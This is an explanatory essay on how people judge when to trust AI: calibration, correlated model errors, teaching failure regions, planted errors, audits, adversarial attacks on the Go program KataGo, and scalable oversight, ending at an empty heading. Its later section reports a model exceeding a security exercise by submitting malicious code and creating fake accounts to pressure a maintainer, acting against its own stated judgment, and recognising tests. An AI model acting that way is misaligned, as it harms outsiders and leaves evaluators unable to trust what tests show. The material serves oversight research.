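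A user may learn something from an outcome and still report the same estimate. Suppose she believes an assistant is 90% accurate and gives that belief the weight of ten observations. One more correct answer should raise her estimate to 90.9%, a change she might not bother to report. One error should lower it to 81.8%, which is harder to ignore. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

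### Whether the skill lasts without feedback

Li and Steyvers did not test what happens to this skill when feedback is late or absent, and they note that decay and transfer are also unexplored. In their model, there is no gap to learn from without an outcome, so *b* and *w* do not change. A user who has already learned to read a system's confidence might therefore keep the skill for a while, if she remembers it and the system stays the same.

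Someone who never received feedback would keep her initial assumptions. The first ten trials show roughly how well those assumptions would serve her, although participants had already begun to learn during those trials. With the reversed signal, she would do worse than by guessing.

An update could make a user's old skill harmful. Suppose a developer replaced the overconfident AI in this experiment with the underconfident one. A user who had learned to accept only answers with at least 75% confidence would now reject nearly all the correct ones, because the new system would typically give them 50% confidence. She would soon notice her mistake if she got feedback, but otherwise she would see only that the new system reported lower confidence.

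### What an answer without doubts means

Language models often answer without stating their confidence, so a user may take a lack of stated doubt as a sign that the model knows the answer. Whether this is justified depends on how often the model guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this. The test allows models to decline to answer. Its *hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals.

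In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was 59%. The rate can also differ greatly between models from the same developer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

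To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose each model answered 60% of the questions correctly and, on the rest, either gave a wrong answer or declined to answer.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 38% |

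If both systems had the same knowledge, an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 11 times as likely to be wrong as one from Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who learned from using Argon that answers without reservations are nearly always right would be badly misled by applying that rule to Astra.

The models differ in knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so the last column probably overstates its errors. The questions are also difficult, and a model has few occasions to guess if it can answer most of the questions it gets. But a user who asks about something obscure can't tell from a single answer which kind of system she is using.

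### Estimating accuracy without answers

When several judges assess the same cases, their disagreements can show how accurate each judge is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example.

A simple version uses three judges and questions with two answers. Suppose that their errors are independent and that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. The earlier formula for agreement can then be rewritten as 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1), where *A*₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to solve for three unknown accuracies:

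(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Judge 1 is then 90% accurate, and the same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Two judges give only one equation with two unknowns, so a reviewer who compares an AI with a reference of unknown quality can't tell which is better.

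Dawid and Skene's own method allows for more than two answers and for judges who lean towards particular ones. It works in rounds:

1. Guess the answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the judges who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

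Later methods build on the same idea. In 2014, Fabio Parisi and colleagues showed how to rank classifiers by accuracy from how their answers vary together. In 2016, Alexander Ratner and colleagues applied a related approach to rough labelling rules written by programmers, and allowed for known dependencies between the rules.

The methods need assumptions because the data alone can't show how accurate the judges are. Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so anyone using the methods has to assume that most of the judges do better than chance.

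The assumption of independent errors is the more troublesome one. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, while a third is 90% accurate and makes its mistakes independently. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third on 74% of cases. The three-judge formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two and 74% for the third, although the third is the most accurate.

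Judges' errors can be correlated even when the judges have nothing in common, because some cases are harder for everyone. If three judges make no mistakes on half the cases and err on 30% of the other half, each is 85% accurate overall, but the formula gives about 88%. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard cases would remove this overestimate, as long as the judges' mistakes are independent within each group. A reviewer who suspects a failure region could also apply the formula to that region alone, but she would still get the wrong answer if all the judges failed on the same cases within it.

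### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models are particularly likely to violate the assumption that errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

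More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Choosing a second model from another company therefore offers limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company shared wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and seven on the second.

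Comparing models with random guessing overstates how unusual their agreement is, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones too. Mistakes in the answer key, like those in *TheoPhysEval*, could also explain part of the pattern, because accurate models would agree on a right answer that is marked wrong.

Tests in other fields have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but independent errors would have largely cancelled out. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of 15 independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time.

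*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical of human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

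Many of the models in these studies are now old. If the link between accuracy and shared mistakes still holds, agreement among today's stronger models will be less informative than agreement among older models was.

Shared mistakes also bias a model that grades other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it gets wrong. The overstatement was especially large for some models from the judge's own company, and could be larger still when a model grades its own work.

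### What disagreement is still good for

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A reviewer can use this even if she can't interpret agreement. Suppose the questions in the thousand-case example have two possible answers and the costs are as before. She runs a second model that also makes ten errors and checks only the cases where the two disagree.

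| Errors the two models share | Disagreements to check | Errors that get through | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on average (independent) | 19.8 | 0.1 | about 22 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 164 |

If the errors are independent, comparing models is far better than checking the failure region, which costs 100 units. If the models share half their errors or more, comparing them is worse than checking the region, though still better than accepting everything and losing 200. The reviewer can't tell which row applies from the number of disagreements, because four disagreements could also mean that the models make two errors each and share none. To find out, she has to check some of the cases on which they agree.

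More models would produce more disagreements. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions about Colombian law. Someone who checked every question on which any model dissented would therefore have missed few errors, but might have had to check a large share of the questions.

A human colleague is less likely than a second model to share a system's mistakes, but people don't always use a colleague's opinion well. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants who saw other people's judgments followed an AI model's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its right advice more often. Their appropriate reliance on the model did not change significantly.

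## Teaching known failures, planting errors and searching for new ones

Agreement and stated confidence are easy to collect because nobody has to establish the right answer. An organisation that is willing to establish right answers has better options. It can tell users where a system fails, plant known errors in their work, or search for failures that nobody has found yet. The first two mostly rely on failures that are already known, so they depend on earlier searches.

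### Finding regions and describing them

A developer's list of wrong outputs is of little use to a user until someone works out what the outputs have in common. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this step. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers. For each one, record what people answer without the AI and whether they rely on the AI when they have it.
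2. Convert each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. For photographs, they used a program that puts pictures and sentences in the same space, so that a caption lies near the pictures it fits.
3. Search this space for a neighbourhood where people would do better if they changed their habits, either by ignoring the AI where they now use it or the reverse. The neighbourhood must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must suit enough of its cases.
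4. Save that region and search for the next one, counting only gains that the earlier regions do not already provide.
5. Show a language model 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and ask it to describe the difference.
6. Find the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst. Add both to the examples, ask for a new description, and repeat.

The last step corrects descriptions that are too broad. For example, one region consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The search for counterexamples found a busy city street at night, and after two more rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

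Users then take a short course. In each lesson, the user tries one case from a region and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description and advice, and can look through other cases from the region. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The method considers only two actions, using the AI's answer and ignoring it. If the AI errs on 15% of a region and people err on 20%, the method advises using the AI. In the thousand-case example, a full check would be worthwhile in such a region, but the method cannot recommend one.

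The method also recovers regions imperfectly. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and its users with known strengths and weaknesses, then measured how well the method found them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of photographs. None of the three rival methods scored higher on any of the three datasets.

### What users do with the descriptions

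In the first user study, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. With the AI's help, people scored 77.2% without the lessons and 82.6% after taking them, a significant improvement. People who took a simpler course, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, scored 80.4%. That is not clearly different from either 77.2% or 82.6%, so the study does not establish that the descriptions caused the improvement.

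In the second study, participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons had no effect on their scores, which were 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for this, the large gap between the AI's accuracy (73%) and that of people working alone (53%), and the AI's convincing explanations.

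Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, wrote the descriptions themselves and showed each one beside the cases it applied to, so users did not have to recognise the region. They recruited 225 people to classify 30 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, or to identify 30 satellite images or birds. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one failure region and one of five in another. Some participants had no AI, some had the AI without descriptions, and some had the AI with descriptions, such as a warning that it was 20% accurate on that type of case.

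Participants who saw the descriptions did better on reviews and birds than those without AI. They did no better on satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90% accuracy. They did not score significantly higher overall on any of the three tasks than participants who had the AI without the descriptions.

Participants who had only the AI were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than participants with no AI, and the descriptions removed this disadvantage. On reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference inside the failure regions. There were only two possible answers, so participants could have scored 80% in the worse region by reversing the AI's answer. But they seem not to have known what to do with the warning, much as many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment ignored a reversed confidence signal instead of inverting it.

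The gain on reviews came from the ordinary cases. Compared with participants who had no AI, those with the AI alone scored about 14 points higher, and those who also saw descriptions scored about 21 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that once people knew where the AI was weak, they relied on it more readily elsewhere. This would be the second half of local distrust, though the difference between the two AI groups is only suggestive.

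### Anticipating errors and getting the answer right

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why lessons had failed on the exam questions. One possibility was that the AI had no regions worth teaching. They judged a region by its *coverage*, the share of all errors that fall in it, and its *error ratio*, the number of wrong outputs in it divided by the number of right ones. They treated a region as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong there at least a third of the time.

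On school mathematics problems sorted by curriculum topic, GPT-3.5 had five such regions, which contained 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which contained 11% of its errors. The failure region in the thousand-case example has a coverage of 75%, but it would not qualify because its error ratio is 7.5/42.5, or 0.18. A user who knows about it can still halve her losses. Stringham and colleagues accept that highly accurate systems may need a lower threshold.

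Another possibility was that the descriptions were poor. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well automatically generated descriptions matched the known regions. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. A much simpler approach, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5. But the test measured only whether a method found the known regions, so it did not penalise a method for also reporting false ones.

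The third possibility was that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had generated, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

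This can happen without any gain in team accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 40% of questions about some subject and the user, working alone, is right on 35%. If she learns to distrust the AI on that subject and answers for herself, her score falls even though she has anticipated its errors correctly. Knowing where the AI fails raises accuracy only if the user has a better alternative, such as her own knowledge, a colleague or a full check. Most people in the exam study had no better alternative.

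The explanation is plausible, but Stringham and colleagues did not measure both outcomes in the same people. Their participants probably knew more about language models than the online workers in the earlier study, and their study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lessons. Since the same imperfect descriptions helped these participants, poor descriptions can't fully explain the earlier result.

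Lessons can also make people's predictions worse. Participants' accuracy in anticipating errors rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people had matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Showing the warning beside the case, as Cabrera and colleagues did, avoids this problem if software can identify which cases belong to the region.

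A user can learn from lessons about a region she never suspected, and an automatic method might find one that surprises the developer too. Both require a set of cases with known answers that includes enough failures from the region, because, as Stringham and colleagues point out, nobody can discover or teach a failure pattern that the data do not contain.

### Planted errors in visual search

Airports use a different remedy for the tendency to miss rare targets. Their *Threat Image Projection* systems insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags. Screeners learn afterwards whether they caught the planted threat. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Many countries require the system, and at many airports a screener who misses too many planted threats must retrain.

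In the 2026 study of probe trials, Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones, using letters instead of luggage. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials, and students got no feedback on these trials. In one block, half the students also did 50 probe trials scattered among the real ones. Every probe contained a T, and afterwards a red circle showed where it was. The other students did 50 extra trials in a row in the middle of the block, and half of those trials contained a T.

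Both versions improved detection in the real trials, with no significant difference between them. False alarms stayed below about 2%, so participants were not simply saying "present" more often. Feedback on the scattered probes could reveal only misses, whereas feedback on every decision mostly corrects false alarms when targets are rare.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. Participants looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of real trials. The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved. When all the probes contained one letter, detection of the other did not improve.

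An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people suggests why. One letter appeared in four fifths of the probes and the other in the remaining fifth. Participants found 76% of the real targets when probes were included and 68% when they were not, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. They looked first at items resembling the letter that was more common in the probes. With probes, they missed 12.5% of targets because they never looked at them, down from 17.8% without. The share of targets they looked straight at but failed to recognise did not fall significantly.

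The last experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Some of the 81 participants got feedback on the probes, while the rest had no way to tell probes from real trials. With both groups combined, detection of the commonly probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not significantly change the size of the improvement. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making people believe a particular target is more common. Feedback may still matter for targets that seldom appear in the probes, because only participants who got feedback improved at finding them.

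### What planted errors could do for people who check AI

These results suggest that a reviewer who regularly sees planted wrong dates will get better at finding wrong dates, but perhaps no better at finding invented court cases. Letters are an extreme test, since a T and an O share almost no features. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category, but nobody has shown this yet.

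Planted errors can also make a reviewer check too much. Suppose 50 planted errors are added to the thousand cases, raising the error rate she meets from 1% to 5.7%. With a sensitivity of 2 and the best criterion for that higher rate, she would catch 86% of the real errors, up from 57%, but she would also check about 174 correct outputs instead of 34. At the example's costs, catching 2.9 more errors would save 57 units, while the extra checks of real cases would cost about 143. Planting errors is worthwhile only if she was checking too little to begin with, as people searching for rare targets often do, or if it makes her better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

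Planted errors can also help measure what share of errors a reviewer misses, and this use may matter more. The reviewer who noticed only 12% of errors estimated the error rate in the failure region at 1.8%, when it was 15%. If she also caught 12% of the planted errors, she could divide 1.8% by 0.12 to get the correct rate.

The correction works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If she caught 36% of the planted errors because they were cruder, she would estimate the error rate at 5%, exactly the rate at which a full check stops being worthwhile. Airports already have this problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images from one European airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% looked wrongly placed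 or aligned or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. They could be catching a smaller share of real ones if they had learned to recognise the artificial images. An AI system's real past errors would be better to plant than invented ones, and silent errors are the hardest to imitate. Whoever plants the errors must also be sure to remove them before anyone acts on the output.

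Planting errors cannot reveal a failure region that nobody suspects, because someone has to choose which errors to plant, though it can expose an unsuspected weakness in the reviewer, such as a kind of error she almost never catches.

### Checking cases at random

A random audit doesn't require the reviewer to suspect where the system fails. Suppose the thousand cases arrive every week and the organisation fully checks 5% of them, chosen at random. On average, 2.5 of the 50 audited cases come from the failure region, and the audit finds about 0.4 errors there and about 0.1 elsewhere. Checking all 50 cases in the region would take the same effort and find 7.5 errors a week, 20 times as many as the random audit finds there. But the reviewer would have to suspect the region already, and she would learn nothing about any other region.

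At 0.4 errors a week, the audit needs eight weeks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error from the region and about 13 weeks, on average, to find five. It costs 50 units a week and saves about 10 by catching errors, for a net cost of 40. Once the reviewer knows the region, she saves 100 units a week, so she would recover the net cost of 13 weeks of auditing in a little over five more weeks, provided the system stays the same. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the audit usually won't find five errors in one version before the next replaces it.

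The reviewer can speed this up by checking more cases that share features with an error she has found. Say the first error turns up after two or three weeks, in a case with ten recorded features that each apply to 5% of cases. She could then check 20 more cases with each feature, or 200 in total. If one of the features marks the failure region, its 20 cases have an 82% chance of containing at least two errors, compared with about one in 60 for an irrelevant feature. However, a quarter of the errors the audit finds will come from outside the region, and following those up won't help her identify it.

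An audit can also find silent errors, as long as the auditor does more than read the output. Otherwise, the audit will make the system look better than it is.

Random audits find a region only as fast as ordinary use produces cases in it. The table assumes the same audit of 50 cases a week and a 15% error rate inside the region.

| Region's share of all cases | Cases audited from it each week | Average wait for the first error |
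|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.7 weeks |
| 1% | 0.5 | 13 weeks |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 133 weeks |

An audit can therefore reveal a region where nobody suspects the system fails, if cases from that region are common enough. Finding a rarer region requires looking beyond the cases that happen to arrive.

### A weakness that ordinary play had not exposed

The clearest example comes from the board game Go. Programs have been stronger than the best human players for years. KataGo, the strongest one that anyone can download, appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they could tell, nobody had exploited before.

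The researchers found them by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned only from its own moves against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers could run the network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

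The first adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version.

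The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and its estimate often did not show that it was losing until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's confidence stays high even many moves after the position is beyond saving, so a user who relied on that confidence would have trusted the program most when it was wrong.

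The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. It loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a failure region.

People could learn to exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other programs in the same way.

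The weakness stayed hidden partly because several programs shared it. A program that trains against itself plays an opponent that has the same weakness and never exploits it. Comparing KataGo with another strong program might not have revealed the problem either, since both could misjudge the same position.

Go results from 2026 show that a system can be much weaker inside a failure region than it usually is. In something like a normal game, the best human still needs a head start. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. People who know the programs' weakness can give them a head start and still win. A month after Shin's win, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat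 the best programs by playing in a deliberately confused way, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

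In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of these two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

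| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks all used rings, which differed in size and in the stones they enclosed. To a human, these variations are slight and about equally hard to defend against. But a program that had learned to handle one version often failed on the next.

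The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks and often made them less successful, especially when the program examined many positions. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

A description of a failure may stay useful to users for longer than a repair. A player who knows to distrust KataGo's judgment of large ring-shaped groups is protected against every version of the ring attack, including those that KataGo's developer has not yet seen. But the player would have had no warning of the gift attack.

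An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a system has no failure regions. Three of the intermediate versions in the nine-round experiment seemed fairly robust, because the adversaries trained against them won few games. The final adversary beat all three versions, even when those versions examined many positions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, so the versions had only looked stronger.

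Of these methods, only adversarial search can find a region that nobody suspects and that ordinary use almost never reaches. For the same reason, it does not show how often the region will matter. Few opponents build such rings by accident, so someone who uses KataGo only to review normal games loses little by not knowing about them. A company whose system faces people who want it to fail cannot assume that they will reach such a region only by accident.

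Go also made the search unusually easy, because the adversary could play as many games as the researchers' budget allowed and the rules determined who had won. Someone looking for silent errors in medical reports or legal advice would first need a judge that can recognise them. If the judge is unreliable, the search may find outputs that fool it rather than real errors.

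## Overseeing systems whose mistakes people cannot check

For much of the work people now give AI systems, no judge can reliably recognise a wrong output. An agent may take thousands of actions overnight, or a model may answer a research question that no expert has settled. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. An overseer can try to apply what she has learned from work she can check to work she can't, or she can rearrange the task so that she only has to check parts of it.

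### Extrapolating from checkable work

The case for carrying knowledge over has three premises:

1. People can map a system's failure regions on cases whose answers they know.
2. The features that mark those regions also mark failures on cases whose answers nobody knows.
3. The system behaves the same way in both kinds of case.

If all three hold, a reviewer can distrust a system on the kinds of input where it is unreliable, even when she cannot check its outputs. A hospital that found its software unreliable on scans from the old machine could give less weight to the software's predictions from those scans, including predictions of a disease that no radiologist can see.

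Mapping known cases is the least doubtful part, but it requires many cases, dependable reference answers, and people who can still do the work themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper and cites some preliminary evidence, but if it is right, people will be able to check fewer cases as they rely more on AI.

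Whether the features that mark failure in checked cases also mark it in unchecked ones depends on why those cases go unchecked. If checking every case is too expensive, an organisation can check a random sample, which will resemble the rest. If the correct answers only become known later, the organisation can wait for them. The argument that the same features apply is weakest when cases are too hard for people to check, because hard cases may fail in ways that easier ones don't.

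Suppose that nobody can check 200 of the thousand cases in the running example. In the other 800, the reviewer finds the failure region, with its 15% error rate. If the same features mark failure among the 200, about ten of those cases fall in the region, and she can take a precaution on each. The remaining 190 should contain about half an error. But suppose half of the 190 involve calculations too long for anyone to follow, and the system errs on 10% of those. They would contain about 9.5 errors, for a loss of 190 units. Her record from the 800 would look the same, and checking more of the checkable cases wouldn't reveal these errors, because none of those cases contains such a calculation.

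Cases with known answers can also flatter a system. People have often published those answers, so a model may have met them in training.

The reviewer can test the carry-over, but only on problems whose answers she can check. She could map failure regions using only problems that took experts less than an hour, then see whether the map predicts errors on problems that took them a week. If it doesn't, she has no reason to trust it on harder ones. If it does, she has some reason to trust it on slightly harder problems, but not on arbitrarily hard ones, as the older AI weather models' errors in record heat illustrate.

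### Models that recognise tests

An incident in July 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that a system behaves alike in both kinds of case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

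In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack in a simulation. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and inserted into the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

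With about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Answers to direct questions are quick to grade, but anyone who relied on them would have badly misjudged what the model did in a long task. Five of the other six models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on how the question was worded.

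The model's written reasoning was a poor guide too. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers also keep such files. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The attack would have been acceptable if that were true, so a monitor that accepted the reasoning would have had no reason to flag the attack.

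In a second experiment, eight models worked through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, all Anthropic models. Anthropic's more recent models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their *alignment*, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

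If a model recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* in the others, the tester observes a rate of (1 − *r*)*m*. The tester would observe a rate of 1% if the model recognised no tests and misbehaved 1% of the time, but also if it recognised 95% of tests and misbehaved in 20% of the rest. Excluding runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test may not fix this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

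A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in use, because the model may be more reckless when it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since during ordinary use some models have also written that they were in a simulation.

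The experiments covered only cybersecurity, so they don't rule out extrapolation in medicine or accounting, where a model may have no reason to treat an audited case differently. An auditor can still protect herself by making audited cases indistinguishable from the rest, for instance by choosing them at random after the system has finished its work.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed a way to rehearse oversight while somebody still knows the answers. In *sandwiching*, the AI sits between non-experts, who know less about a subject than it does, and experts, who know more. An experiment works like this:

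1. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer reliably and that the AI answers better than non-experts do.
2. Non-experts try to get correct answers with the AI's help. They use the oversight method under test and cannot consult the experts.
3. The researchers compare the results with the experts' answers.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of oversight in 2022. People who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered more questions correctly than the assistant alone or people without it.

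Sandwiching is good at exposing methods that fail. If non-experts using a method accept errors that an expert would catch, experts have little reason to expect that method to protect them from a system more capable than they are. Sandwiching also lets researchers compare methods on the same questions. A success is less informative, because researchers have to extrapolate from it to more capable systems. Experts can grade only the mistakes they recognise, and the gap between a novice and today's AI may be smaller than the gap between an expert and a later AI.

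The size of that gap seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Every method they tried succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Turning an answer into steps

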